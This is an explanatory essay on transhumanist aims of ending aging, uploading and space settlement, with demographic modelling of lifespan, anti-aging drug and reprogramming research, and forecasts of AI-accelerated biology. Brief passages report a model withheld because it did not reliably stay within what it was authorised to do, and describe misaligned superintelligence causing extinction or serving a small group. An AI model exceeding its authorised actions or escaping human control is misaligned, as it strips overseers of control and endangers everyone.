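# Ending aging, uploading minds and settling the galaxy: the transhumanist goals and what advanced AI does to them

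## What transhumanists hope for and why advanced AI matters to it

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits, including aging and death. Its supporters hope for many things, including better memories and steadier moods, but three goals are the most ambitious. The first is to slow, stop or reverse aging so that people live much longer in good health. The second is uploading, which means copying the workings of a person's brain into a computer so accurately that the person's mind continues there. The third is to settle space.

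Ending aging, uploading minds and settling the galaxy all depend on research that has so far gone slowly. Advanced AI matters to these goals because it might do much of that research. But if it escaped human control, it might also kill the people hoping for the results or take away their control over the future.

The philosopher Max More gave the word "transhumanism" its modern sense. *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* (More, 2013) repeats his 1990 definition, which covers philosophies of life that favor using science and technology to continue and speed up the evolution of intelligent beings "beyond its currently human form and human limitations". He argues that older humanists tried to improve people only through education and culture. Transhumanists also want to change human biology, and they call someone "posthuman" who has changed so much that "human" no longer fits. More's posthumans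 would not suffer disease, aging or inevitable death, though he expects them to have other troubles.

*What is Transhumanism?*, a long FAQ from the movement's international membership organisation, Humanity+, formally defines transhumanism in two parts. The first is the view that fundamentally improving the human condition is possible and desirable, especially by developing technologies that eliminate aging and enhance people's capacities, and by making them widely available. The second is a field of study that covers both the promise and the dangers of these technologies.

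Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who helped to found that organisation, wanted something short enough for conversation. In *Transhumanist Declaration*, an email to fellow transhumanists, Bostrom (1998) recalled his old formula, "we can and should use technology to overcome our biological limitations", and replaced it with a sentence that also predicted a dramatic transformation of human life. The prediction and the recommendation are separate claims, since someone can expect the transformation and dread it, or welcome the idea but doubt that it will ever happen.

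*The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998) is a joint statement by 22 authors, the first version of which was announced by email. In the wording that Humanity+ adopted in 2009, its opening paragraph expresses the hope of overcoming "aging, cognitive shortcomings, involuntary suffering, and our confinement to planet Earth", which covers two of the three goals, ending aging and settling space. It does not mention uploading by name, but it favours wide personal choice over enhancement technologies in general. Its list of urgent priorities puts reducing existential risks first, ahead of preserving life and health.

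### Where the goals came from

The wish to escape death is as old as written stories. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) starts with Gilgamesh, the Sumerian king who finds a herb of immortality and loses it to a snake. The hope that engineers might make this escape possible is much more recent. In nineteenth-century Russia, the Orthodox Christian philosopher Nikolai Fyodorov taught that humanity's "common task" was to resurrect its ancestors (Villegas, 2023, *The desire to upload*). Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who met Fyodorov as a young man in Moscow and later worked out the basic mathematics of rocket flight, argued that people should spread into space.

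In Britain, the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane started a similar discussion in 1923 with a bestselling essay on what science might do to human life. He predicted that people would greet each new biological invention as a perversion. In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), the crystallographer J. D. Bernal speculated about space colonies, bionic implants, and improving minds through psychology and social science.

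The biologist Julian Huxley, the first director-general of UNESCO, used the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay. His version was milder than More's, because he pictured "man remaining man, but transcending himself", whereas More sees the human form as one point on an evolutionary path. According to More, the later movement coined the word independently and learned of Huxley's use years afterwards.

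Robert Ettinger's *The Prospect of Immortality* (1964) proposed something individuals could do immediately. Ettinger reasoned that chemical activity stops at a low enough temperature and that medicine keeps improving. Doctors could therefore freeze a person who had just died and keep the body in liquid nitrogen until future doctors could repair both the freezing damage and the original cause of death. This practice, cryonics, also requires that freezing preserve enough of the brain's structure to repair and that somebody keep the body cold in the meantime. As Bostrom relates, two of the first cryonics organisations went bankrupt and let their patients thaw, and it became widely known that ice crystals severely damage cells. Later methods reduce ice formation, but no one has revived a frozen person.

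These interests had separate followings until the late 1980s. More and Tom Morrow launched *Extropy Magazine* in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992, and its email list brought together people interested in life extension, AI and space. Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, partly to win academic respect and to shed what critics saw as cultishness. By 2005 it had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries, and it later renamed itself Humanity+. Politically, the early extropians leaned libertarian, while the sociologist James Hughes wanted governments to regulate the new technologies and make them available to everyone. Much of this history comes from Bostrom, who was a participant and not neutral, though he also covers opponents such as Francis Fukuyama, who called transhumanism the world's most dangerous idea.

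### How the goals depend on one another

Longer life takes practical priority because a person has to be alive when the later technology arrives. The organisation Humanity+ says that no human can become posthuman by any present means, and gives this as the main reason transhumanists care so much about life extension and cryonics. Villegas notes that the inventor Ray Kurzweil published a book of personal health advice based on the same reasoning. The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey took that reasoning to its limit with the idea of longevity escape velocity, the point at which medicine adds more than one year of remaining life expectancy each year.

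If medical progress adds six months every year to the life expectancy of someone with fifteen years left, that person still loses six months a year, and the fifteen years stretch to thirty. If progress adds more than a year every year, the person's remaining life expectancy grows. That would take a continuing series of advances rather than one good drug, with each advance arriving before the gains from the last one run out.

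Uploading would also extend life, because an upload would have no cells to age and its owner could store back-up copies in case of accidents. Villegas treats it as one of three ways transhumanists hope to live longer, alongside biological treatment and gradually replacing the body with machinery. Uploading could also be combined with cryonics, since Humanity+ expects that technicians could scan a frozen brain if enough of its structure survived.

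The link between uploading and space settlement is at least as strong. A ship with living passengers has to carry air, food and shelter for the whole journey, whereas an upload is information and could travel as a signal at the speed of light. But the signal needs a receiver with a computer attached, so some machine must have made the slow journey first.

Uploads would in turn need the resources of space, because they could multiply by copying themselves. Humanity+ warns that resources could quickly become scarce unless someone regulated the copying. Other planets and stars offer far more matter and energy than Earth, but an unchecked population would eventually outgrow even that supply. If settlers travel no faster than light, after a time *t* they can have reached at most a sphere of radius *ct*, where *c* is the speed of light. The volume of that sphere, and roughly the resources in it,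 grows as *t*³, while an unchecked population grows exponentially, as *e*<sup>*rt*</sup>, where *r* is its growth rate.

Suppose a population doubles every 50 years. Between the thousandth and the two-thousandth year of expansion, the reachable volume grows eightfold, while the population doubles twenty times and so grows about a millionfold. Humanity+ concludes that settling space can only postpone scarcity, and that lasting growth in average wealth requires some limit on the number of new people. Lifespan makes little difference to this result, because a population of mortals that doubles every 50 years would face the same scarcity.

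These links don't oblige anyone to want all three goals. According to More, most transhumanists are functionalists, who think that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, so a mind could in principle run on any material that plays the same roles. A few believe instead that the self is tied to the human body, which gives them good reason to want medicine for aging but none to upload. Someone else might favour mining asteroids but think eighty years of life is enough.

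Transhumanism can also succeed in part. Humanity+ insists that success does not depend on any single thing, and that people who never reach immortality may still live healthier lives because of the attempt. Each goal needs its own evidence. A drug that reversed aging in every organ would not show whether a copied mind is the same person as the original, and a working colony on Mars would not bring a cure for old age any closer.

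### AI as the means and as the danger

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people can. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, including, according to Humanity+, scientific creativity and social skill. It might surpass people through speed alone. A human-like mind running a thousand times faster would do a thousand days' thinking in a day, so an upload on a fast computer could become a kind of superintelligence. A superintelligence might also think in better ways, which speed alone would not achieve, since a dog's brain would not gain a human intellect however fast it ran.

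The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that the second kind could follow quickly from the first machine to outdo humans. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that beat every human at all intellectual work would design better machines than humans can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and the machine that started it "the last invention that man need ever make". His argument shows that each improvement could lead to another, but not how fast, because each might be harder to find than the last. Bostrom records that transhumanists disagree about whether to expect any sudden change.

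Their predicted dates also warrant caution. In 1993 the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge predicted that humans would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, but they still lacked it at the end of 2023. Humanity+ repeated a common guess that the first general-purpose machine for building things atom by atom might appear around 2018, give or take a decade.

AI has nevertheless advanced a great deal. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that by its own measurements it had an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks of a few days' length under human direction. Later that month Reuters reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, that the company had dropped the planned October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept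 to what it was authorised to do. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive still differ widely. In July 2026 the forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was October 2032, while *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) gave a median expert date of 2050, using a demanding definition of AGI and assuming it arrives this century.

Alignment is the work of making an AI pursue the aims its makers intend. A misaligned AI pursues aims they did not intend and would reject. Humanity+ warns that a superintelligence merely indifferent to human welfare could cause our extinction. Giving the AI a list of rules would not obviously help. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first to work on the problem, argued that simple commands like those in Isaac Asimov's robot stories would have deadly consequences that nobody intended. Bostrom describes Yudkowsky's alternative,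 which is to build the AI to work out what people would decide if they were better informed and better able to reflect.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. When Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, he included outcomes short of extinction that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life from Earth. Humanity+ gives the example of a superintelligence that faithfully serves one person or a small group. Nearly everyone else could permanently lose the future, even though the system obeyed its makers exactly as they wanted.

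AI is unlike any other tool for pursuing the three goals. Repairing old cells, modelling neurons and designing spacecraft are all research problems, and a machine that could do research well could work on all of them at once. On this basis, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, forecasts that AI could compress decades of biology into a few years. But the same skill at planning and invention would be just as useful to an AI with other aims. If uploading proves impossible, doctors can still treat aging, whereas an AI that killed everyone would end all three hopes. Humanity+ names existential disaster as the way to fail completely, and thinks it "unduly optimistic" to put the chance of one, from all causes, below 20 percent. That figure dates from about 2003 and is a judgment unsupported by any calculation.

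In the same set of answers, Humanity+ also argues for haste. About 150,000 people die every day, so by its count, a week's delay in life extension and the technologies behind it causes a million avoidable deaths. That count is too high because it includes deaths from all causes, and even a perfect treatment for aging would not stop wars or car crashes. But aging accounts for a large part of the total, and the argument holds even with a lower count. Humanity+ wanted "maximal speed" in at least some fields, but also wanted anyone building a superintelligence to make a strong case, before switching it on, that doing so was safer than the alternatives. In 2003 people could follow both pieces of advice by developing the medicine quickly and the AI slowly, but that becomes much harder if AI is the fastest way to the medicine.

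## How aging kills and what might slow or reverse it

Aging kills mostly through disease. Heart attacks, cancer, strokes and dementia are rare at 25 and common at 85, and a fall or flu that a young adult would recover from can kill an old one. Demographers therefore measure aging by how the mortality hazard, the chance that a person will die within the next year, rises with age.

### Why curing cancer would add only about three years

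Benjamin Gompertz, a self-taught English mathematician who worked in insurance, published the basic pattern in 1825. Through adult life the hazard grows exponentially:

*h*(*x*) = *A* · *e*<sup>*Bx*</sup>

In this formula *x* is age, *A* sets the level of the hazard and *B* sets how steeply it climbs. The human hazard doubles about every eight years, so *B* is ln 2 / 8, or about 0.087. The law fits only adults. Children's risk of death falls to a low point between the ages of 5 and 15. *Somatic mutations impose an entropic upper bound on human lifespan* (Efimov, Fedotov and colleagues, 2026) finds that the exponential climb typically begins around 30, in some countries after a flat stretch in the twenties.

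A simple model of mortality sets the hazard at 0.0007 for a 20-year-old, or seven deaths a year among 10,000 people, keeps it flat until 30, and then doubles it every eight years. The hazard reaches 0.022 at 70 and 0.127 at 90, and people who reach 30 die at 79 on average. US life expectancy at birth was 79.0 years in 2024, according to the CDC, so this rough model is realistic enough to experiment with.

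A life table follows an imaginary group of people, applies the hazard at each age and counts the survivors. To find out what a cure would be worth, researchers recalculate the table on the assumption that nobody dies of the disease in question, as *The price of curing cancer* does for German patients. Cancer causes roughly a fifth of American deaths. Suppose, for simplicity, that it makes up a fifth of the hazard at every age. Out of 1,000 people alive at 30, the numbers still alive later would be:

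| | At 50 | At 70 | At 90 | At 100 | Average age at death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary aging | 963 | 778 | 234 | 31 | 79 |
| No deaths from cancer | 970 | 818 | 312 | 62 | 82 |
| Hazard held at 0.0007 | 986 | 972 | 959 | 952 | about 1,460 |

Curing every cancer would add about two and a half years to life expectancy. Calculations from real death records give similar figures. Olshansky's *The Battle for Long Life Has Been Accomplished* gives a gain of about three years for curing cancer and four and a half for curing heart disease. *Analysis of Sex, Age and Disease Factors Contributing to Prolonged Life Expectancy* finds that eliminating cancer deaths in Japan in 1995 would have added 3.84 years for men and 2.76 for women.

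The gain is small because a man whom doctors save from cancer at 80 is still 80, with an 80-year-old's heart, arteries and immune system, and something else will probably kill him fairly soon. Gompertz's law shows how soon. If a cure removes a fraction *f* of the hazard at every age, what remains is (1 − *f*) · *A* · *e*<sup>*Bx*</sup>, and that is exactly the hazard of someone younger by

*s* = −ln(1 − *f*) / *B* years.

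Removing one fifth of the risk of death at every age would add 2.6 years of life. Halving the risk at every age would add about eight years, because the risk of death doubles about every eight years as people age. Each further eight years would require halving the remaining risk again. Olshansky, a demographer at the University of Illinois Chicago, estimates that curing all fatal diseases would raise life expectancy to about 90.

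The bottom row of the table assumes that people stop aging at 30 but go on having accidents and catching infections at the same rate as before. With a constant hazard *h*, the share of people still alive after *t* years is *e*<sup>−*ht*</sup>, and the average remaining life is 1/*h*, or about 1,400 years when *h* is 0.0007 per year. Half the group would be dead within 990 years, and a few would live for many thousands. The hazard for Swiss 20-year-olds is only half as high, and Efimov and colleagues use it to calculate a median lifespan of 1,992 years. These figures are not forecasts, because they assume that roads, wars and epidemics stay as dangerous as they are now for a thousand years or more. They do show that little of the risk of death in a rich country would remain without aging.

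Even slowing aging would add more years of life than curing any one disease. If the risk of death doubled every sixteen years after age 30 instead of every eight, the average age at death in this model would rise from 79 to about 114. Olshansky doubts that people will live much longer this century, but he accepts this reasoning. He compares treating one disease at a time to whack-a-mole and wants medicine to target aging, which makes all of the diseases more likely.

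### What goes wrong in an aging body

Aging has no single cause. Biologists usually start from a list called the hallmarks of aging, which Carlos López-Otín and colleagues drew up in 2013 and extended to twelve in 2023. A hallmark should appear as animals age, speed up aging when experimenters make it worse, and offer some prospect of slowing aging when they correct it.

Several hallmarks of aging affect DNA and how cells use it. DNA accumulates damage, and telomeres, the protective caps on the ends of chromosomes, get shorter. Epigenetic marks, chemical tags that help determine which genes a cell uses, drift from their youthful pattern. Elsewhere in the cell, misfolded proteins build up, the system that breaks down and recycles worn parts falters, and mitochondria, which supply most of the cell's energy, work less well. The pathways that sense nutrients start to favour growth over repair.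 Some cells become senescent, meaning they stop dividing but stay in the tissue and release inflammatory signals. Stem cells run low, communication between cells deteriorates, inflammation becomes chronic and the mix of gut bacteria changes.

These processes feed one another, so a doctor can't tell from the list which one to treat first. The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey thinks medicine can avoid much of the difficulty by periodically repairing damage before it does serious harm, instead of preventing it. Prevention would mean altering the normal metabolism that produces the damage, which is hard to do without harming the patient because everything in metabolism is connected.

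He sorts the damage into seven kinds: lost cells, cells that divide too much, cells that ought to have died, mutations in the mitochondria, waste inside cells, waste between them, and chemical links that stiffen tissue. For each he proposes a type of repair, such as stem cells to replace lost ones or enzymes to digest waste. The plan is attractive because researchers could carry it out without a complete theory of aging. But nobody has performed all seven kinds of repair together in a mammal, and the list may be incomplete.

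Some damage may also be impossible to repair with any foreseeable treatment. Efimov and colleagues asked how long people would live if medicine cured every part of aging except somatic mutations, the DNA changes that build up in the body's cells during life. They held the ordinary risk of death constant at that of a Swiss 30-year-old, which by itself gives a median lifespan of 1,759 years. They then assumed that mutations kill cells at a constant rate *μ*, so the number of cells *X* in an organ that cannot replace them shrinks as d*X*/d*t* = −*μX*. The organ fails when too few cells are left.

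Most neurons and heart muscle cells last a lifetime and do not divide, so the brain and heart fail first, and the median lifespan drops to 156 years. The liver can replace its cells and keeps working for thousands of years. With the organs combined, Efimov and colleagues estimate a median lifespan of 146 to 194 years.

That range depends on how many cells an organ can lose and how often a mutation is lethal, and biologists know neither figure well. The model's estimates are generous because it counts only mutations that kill cells, not those that start cancers. But it also excludes large-scale replacement of cells, which is part of de Grey's plan and could extend the limit. The mutations may not matter much to someone who wants to live to 150, but living for a thousand years would require a way to renew the brain's neurons without losing the memories they hold.

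### What longevity escape velocity would take

De Grey does not expect to conquer aging in one go. *Escape Velocity* (de Grey, 2004) discusses a radio debate between the biologist David Sinclair and the bioethicist Leon Kass, who opposes life extension. Sinclair tried to reassure Kass that science could extend human lifespan only modestly, perhaps by 30 percent. Kass replied that modest successes tend to spur researchers on to much larger ones. De Grey thought Kass had the better argument, though he hopes for the outcome Kass fears.

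Gompertz's law makes it possible to say how quickly the later successes would have to come. Suppose medicine lowers the hazard at every age by a steady proportion each year, so that after *t* years it is *A* · *e*<sup>*Bx* − *rt*</sup>, where *r* is the pace of medical progress. Someone who is *x*<sub>0</sub> years old today will then be *x*<sub>0</sub> + *t*, with a hazard of

*A* · *e*<sup>*Bx*<sub>0</sub></sup> · *e*<sup>(*B* − *r*)*t*</sup>.

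If *r* equals *B*, progress exactly cancels the effect of growing older. The person's risk of death and remaining life expectancy stay constant, so medicine is adding one year of life expectancy per year. To do this, it must cut the risk of death at every age by about 8.3 percent annually, halving it every eight years, for as long as the person wants to stay alive.

Recent progress has been much slower. Life expectancy at birth in the world's longest-lived populations has risen by an average of six and a half years since 1990, according to SciTechDaily's *New Research Suggests That We Are Nearing the Limit of Human Life*. The data end in 2019, so the gain is about 0.22 years per year. In the model, that rate corresponds to cutting hazards by a little under 2 percent annually, and reaching escape velocity would require progress more than four times as fast.

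A person's age when they start to benefit also matters a great deal. At exactly the break-even pace, a 60-year-old's hazard in this model stays at 0.0094, which gives another 106 years on average. An 80-year-old's stays at 0.053, which gives only 19. To do better, the 80-year-old would need treatments that reverse aging. A drug that only slows aging helps people most if they start it young.

### Drugs that make mice live longer

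Rapamycin has the best record of any drug against aging. Doctors use it to stop patients from rejecting transplanted organs. It blocks mTORC1, a group of proteins that promotes cell growth when nutrients are plentiful. Cells then build less protein and recycle more of their worn parts.

The strongest early evidence came from the Interventions Testing Program, which the US National Institute on Aging funds to test possible anti-aging compounds. Three laboratories run each experiment in parallel, using genetically varied mice so that results don't depend on the quirks of one inbred strain. In 2009 the programme reported that rapamycin lengthened the lives of mice that first received it at 20 months, which is old for a mouse. Maximum lifespan rose by 9 percent in males and 14 percent in females, according to *Nutrient-Response Pathways in Healthspan and Lifespan Regulation*, and higher doses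 worked better. *Bench to bedside*, a 2026 review, counts at least twelve other groups that have since run lifespan studies of rapamycin in mice, and calls it the most reproducible drug of its kind.

Rapamycin can work better in combination with other drugs. In *The geroprotectors trametinib and rapamycin combine additively to extend mouse healthspan and lifespan*, Gkioni, Nespital and colleagues (2025) combined it with trametinib, a melanoma drug that blocks another growth pathway, Ras–MEK–ERK. Earlier work in fruit flies had shown that rapamycin, trametinib and lithium together lengthened median life by 48 percent. Gkioni and colleagues followed 876 mice from the age of six months, with about 100 to 120 of each sex in each of four groups. One group received ordinary food, one rapamycin in alternate weeks, one a low dose of trametinib continuously, and one both drugs.

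| Gain over untreated mice | Females, median | Males, median | Females, maximum | Males, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trametinib | 7.2% | 10.2% | not significant | 15.8% |
| Rapamycin | 17.4% | 16.6% | 16.5% | 18.3% |
| Both | 34.9% | 27.4% | 32.4% | 26.1% |

In their discussion section, Gkioni and colleagues give the lifespan gain for females on both drugs as 29 percent rather than 34.9 percent, without explaining the difference. Either figure is large for mammals eating ordinary amounts of food. Mice on both drugs also had fewer liver tumours and less inflammation in several organs, and their heart function declined more slowly, but they did no better on a treadmill or in a test of coordination. Rapamycin raised blood sugar, caused fat to build up in the liver and damaged the testes, and adding trametinib did not prevent any of these effects.

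Some of the extra life may come from holding back cancer, which is very common in these animals. At 24 months, about half of the untreated females and 70 percent of the untreated males had liver tumours. Delayed tumours probably don't explain the whole result, because trametinib alone lengthened life without significantly reducing tumours. If they did, the result would mean much less for people, who would gain only about three years from a complete cure for cancer.

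Nobody knows how these percentages would translate to people, but the hazard ratios that Gkioni and colleagues report allow a rough estimate. Multiplying those ratios shows that, at any given age, mice on both drugs died at about 15 percent of the untreated rate if female and 27 percent if male. If the drugs cut human death rates by the same proportions from early adulthood, Gompertz's law implies roughly 22 extra years of life for women and 15 for men. That would be far more than any medicine has achieved in adults, but well short of escape velocity. Going by the male figure, doctors would need another equally strong treatment within 15 years, and it would have to work on top of the first.

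No trial has shown that rapamycin makes people live longer, and human trials have so far measured much narrower effects. In one, 25 people aged 70 to 95 took either 1 milligram a day or a placebo for eight weeks, and red blood cells and haemoglobin fell in the treated group. *Geroprotective Effects of Drugs Modulating Metabolic Pathways* reports that in other small trials, low doses of rapamycin or its relative everolimus improved some immune responses, particularly to vaccines, without severe side effects. It also lists metabolic problems and weakened immunity as long-term concerns. Some people already take rapamycin on their own initiative, hoping to age more slowly.

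### Making old cells behave like young ones

Partial reprogramming aims to reverse aging in old cells. In 2006 and 2007 Shinya Yamanaka showed that four transcription factors, proteins that switch genes on and off, could turn an adult cell into something like an embryonic stem cell, able to become almost any other type. A complete reset would be disastrous inside a living body, since a nerve cell that lost its identity would stop doing its job and might form a tumour. Researchers therefore switch the factors on only briefly, hoping to restore a youthful pattern of gene activity while the cell keeps its identity. Many also leave out one of the four, c-MYC, because it is linked to cancer.

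The animal results for reprogramming are promising but harder to judge than those for rapamycin. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five*, an essay in favour of longer lives, lists reprogramming among the methods that have extended lifespan in animals. NDTV's *Sci-Fi Becomes Reality* describes trials in which old mice and monkeys regrew connections in the optic nerve and recovered lost vision. But the eye is a small part of the body, and a treatment that helps one tissue may be unsafe in another.

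Sinclair thinks that aging comes mostly from the loss of epigenetic information, and that old cells keep enough of a record of their youth for a treatment to restore what was lost. If he is right, one kind of therapy, reprogramming, could help many organs. But reprogramming changes how cells use their genes without changing their DNA sequence, so it would not correct the somatic mutations that Efimov and colleagues worry about.

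Sinclair co-founded Life Biosciences, the Boston company that began the first human trial. On 9 June 2026 the company announced that a first participant had received its gene therapy, ER-100 (Life Biosciences, 2026). Ledford (2026) reported the news for *Nature* in *World-first*. The trial is for people with one of two optic nerve diseases, open-angle glaucoma or a sudden loss of blood supply known as NAION. In both, the retinal cells that connect the eye to the brain die or stop working, and they do not grow back on their own.

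Doctors inject one eye with a harmless virus carrying the genes for three of Yamanaka's factors, OCT4, SOX2 and KLF4. The genes stay off until the patient takes the antibiotic doxycycline. Patients take it daily for eight weeks, along with a steroid to calm any immune reaction to the virus. Refractor's *Anti-aging gene therapy makes old cells young again in landmark human trial* reports that the trial is planned for about 18 people and that researchers chose the eye partly because any harm should stay local.

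On 8 October, Life Biosciences (2026) released interim results for three people with glaucoma, all on the lowest dose. After 56 days, none had suffered a serious adverse event. Two did better on a standard test of how well they could detect faint lights across their field of view. In each of those two, at least 28 percent of the tested points improved by more than 4 decibels, the test's unit. The trial's safety board recommended moving on to a dose three times as large.

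These results provide limited evidence about safety and even less about eyesight. There was no comparison group, everyone knew who was getting the treatment, and people's scores on such tests vary between visits and often improve with practice. Eight weeks is also too short to rule out cancer. The company has shown only that doctors can switch on reprogramming factors in three human eyes without immediate harm.

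Treating the whole body would be far harder. *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, a 2025 paper co-written by a specialist in cancer cell biology, doubts that any of the main proposals, including reprogramming, will let people live as long as they like. It argues that because the body works as an integrated whole, holding back aging without damaging side effects would be exceedingly difficult. The paper does not claim to prove this impossible, and the eye trial could not settle the question.

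### Why some demographers expect no great change this century

Olshansky has argued since 1990 that life expectancy is close to a plateau of about 85 (88 for women and 82 for men). In 2024 he and three colleagues published *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* in *Nature Aging*. They used death records from Hong Kong, the United States and the eight countries where people live longest, including Japan, Switzerland and South Korea. They defined "radical life extension" as a rise in life expectancy of about 0.3 years per year, which was the pace for much of the twentieth century and is less than a third of what escape velocity requires.

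*Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, an article on the longevity news site Lifespan.io, summarizes research showing that gains in life expectancy have slowed markedly since 1990. In the United States, they had nearly stopped even before the COVID-19 pandemic. At current death rates, a newborn girl in the populations studied has on average a 5.1 percent chance of reaching 100, and a newborn boy 1.8 percent. Even in Hong Kong, where the chances are highest, they are 12.8 percent for girls and 4.4 percent for boys. Deaths are also bunching into a narrower range of ages, as one would expect if medicine were preventing early deaths without changing how fast people age.

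The paper also calculates that raising men's life expectancy from 82 to 83 would require cutting their death rate from all causes by 9.5 percent, and raising women's from 88 to 89 would require a 20.3 percent cut. The simple model used above gives a figure of about 8 percent for each extra year, close to the men's figure but far below the women's. If the women's figure is right, progress gets harder at high life expectancies even faster than Gompertz's law implies.

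Critics mostly accept these findings but object to the title. Nobody in the death records had received a treatment that slows or reverses aging, because no proven one exists. Blagosklonny (2021) made a similar point in *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans* about claims that human life has a natural limit near 122 years, the oldest recorded age at death. In animals, he writes, diet, drugs and genetic changes postpone the diseases of aging and extend maximum lifespan, whereas human medicine has only treated the diseases one by one. De Grey told Lifespan.io that the 2024 paper gives solid evidence that large gains need breakthroughs against aging, but no basis for calling such breakthroughs implausible.

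That reply is a good objection to the word "implausible", since records from before a treatment exists cannot show whether one will arrive or how strong it will be. Olshansky and his co-authors concede nearly as much when they write that their limits "are not brick walls for longevity". But the reply gives no reason to expect a breakthrough. The case for one rests on mice that live a third longer, old animals that regain their sight, and the hope that people will respond the same way. Three decades of better medicine have added only about six years to life expectancy. Anyone who expects radical life extension this century is therefore counting on a new kind of treatment, perhaps one that AI helps to find, because the trend so far doesn't support that expectation.

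Steven Austad, a biologist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, bet Olshansky real money in 2000 that the first person to live to 150 had already been born. Both men agree that Austad can win only if somebody finds a way to treat aging itself, probably by the middle of this century. Austad considers the 2024 paper well done but says it "changes nothing about our bet."

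## How much AI could speed up the defeat of aging

To reach longevity escape velocity, medicine would have to improve more than four times as fast as it has since 1990. The heads of several AI companies expect AI to achieve this and more. Dario Amodei, who worked in biology and neuroscience before he ran Anthropic, makes the most detailed case in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He predicts that AI could produce 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years, and thinks people might then live to about 150.

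### The case for a century of biology in a decade

The 5 to 10 years in Amodei's forecast begin when "powerful AI" arrives. He pictures this as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning a vast number of copies of an AI that can match or beat the best human scientists. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer.

He then asks how much all that intelligence would help, since a laboratory waiting for cells to grow gains little from another genius. He sees three main obstacles in biology: poor data, slow experiments and the extreme complexity of living things. Clinical trials later add rules and paperwork. Many biologists conclude that AI can analyse the data they already have but can't produce better data.

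Amodei replies that they are picturing the wrong kind of AI. He means a "virtual biologist" that does all of a biologist's work. It would choose the experiments, run them through laboratory robots or by instructing people, as a professor instructs graduate students, and invent new methods when existing ones fell short.

He estimates that more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things. His main example is the gene-editing tool CRISPR. He thinks that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. The discoveries also tend to come later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use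 it to edit genes. Many successful projects were small and poorly funded, so a lack of money does not seem to have been the main obstacle. Since most of these discoveries do not depend on one another, AI researchers could pursue many at once.

At ten times the normal rate, 5 to 10 years of research would produce 50 to 100 years of progress. Amodei doubts that AI could do a century's work in one year, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones, and researchers have to repeat experiments a certain number of times to learn what they can't work out by logic.

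The tenfold figure is a guess, as Amodei himself says. The evidence for it comes from discoveries that succeeded, and missed opportunities look more obvious in hindsight than they were. People who make several great discoveries may also owe some of them to well-equipped laboratories and good colleagues. Even if Amodei is right about the tools, turning them into medicine takes a long time. Scientists showed in 2012 that CRISPR could cut DNA wherever they chose, and regulators first approved a medicine based on it in late 2023. At that pace, most treatments from a decade of great discoveries would reach patients in the following decade.

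### Would a compressed century double the human lifespan?

Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO says AI will help us live longer and cure disease* quotes Amodei's argument that faster progress in biology could lead to much longer lives. Life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to about 75, so he considers it "on trend" for a compressed twenty-first century to double it again, to 150. He adds that drugs have already raised the maximum lifespan of rats by up to 50 percent and that some turtles live for 200 years. People who lived to 150 might survive long enough to reach escape velocity, though he says there is no guarantee that biology allows this. He has since said that, with AI, a doubling might come in 5 to 10 years, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*.

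The historical trend is a weak argument for a life expectancy of 150. Life expectancy has grown by adding years, and nothing in the record suggests that it doubles every century. Economics from the Top Down's *The Human Lifespan Probably has an Upper Limit … and Why That’s Good* (2026) calculates that each year of the twentieth century added about a quarter of a year to life expectancy worldwide. If that continued, the world average would reach 91 in 2100 and would not pass 150 until the mid-twenty-fourth century. Amodei acknowledges that most of the early gain came from saving children, and rich countries have few child deaths left to prevent.

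If each halving of the risk of death adds eight years of life, raising life expectancy from 79 to 150 would take nearly nine halvings, leaving death rates at about 1/470 of what they are now. Alternatively, medicine could slow aging itself. In the simple model from the last chapter, people would live to 150 on average if their risk of death doubled every 26 years after the age of 30 instead of every eight, which means aging at less than a third of the usual speed.

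If life expectancy kept pace with discovery, a tenfold speedup would be more than enough for escape velocity, which requires life expectancy to rise by at least one year per year. Ten times the recent gain of 0.22 years per year would be 2.2. But life expectancy has not obviously kept pace with discovery in recent decades. Gains in the longest-lived countries slowed after 1990, while biologists were sequencing the human genome and learning to edit genes.

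### What the heads of AI companies promise, and what they sell

*Will AI solve medicine?*, by Dattani and Trefethen, quotes Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, as saying that AI might help to cure all disease "maybe within the next decade or so." He has also suggested that AI could shrink a decade of drug discovery to weeks. His favourite evidence is AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins and won its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

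In July 2026 Amodei admitted to the medical news site STAT that AI was not yet producing ten years of scientific progress every year, the speed he had forecast, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster*. He blamed the limits of current AI, researchers' ability to use it, and the infrastructure around them.

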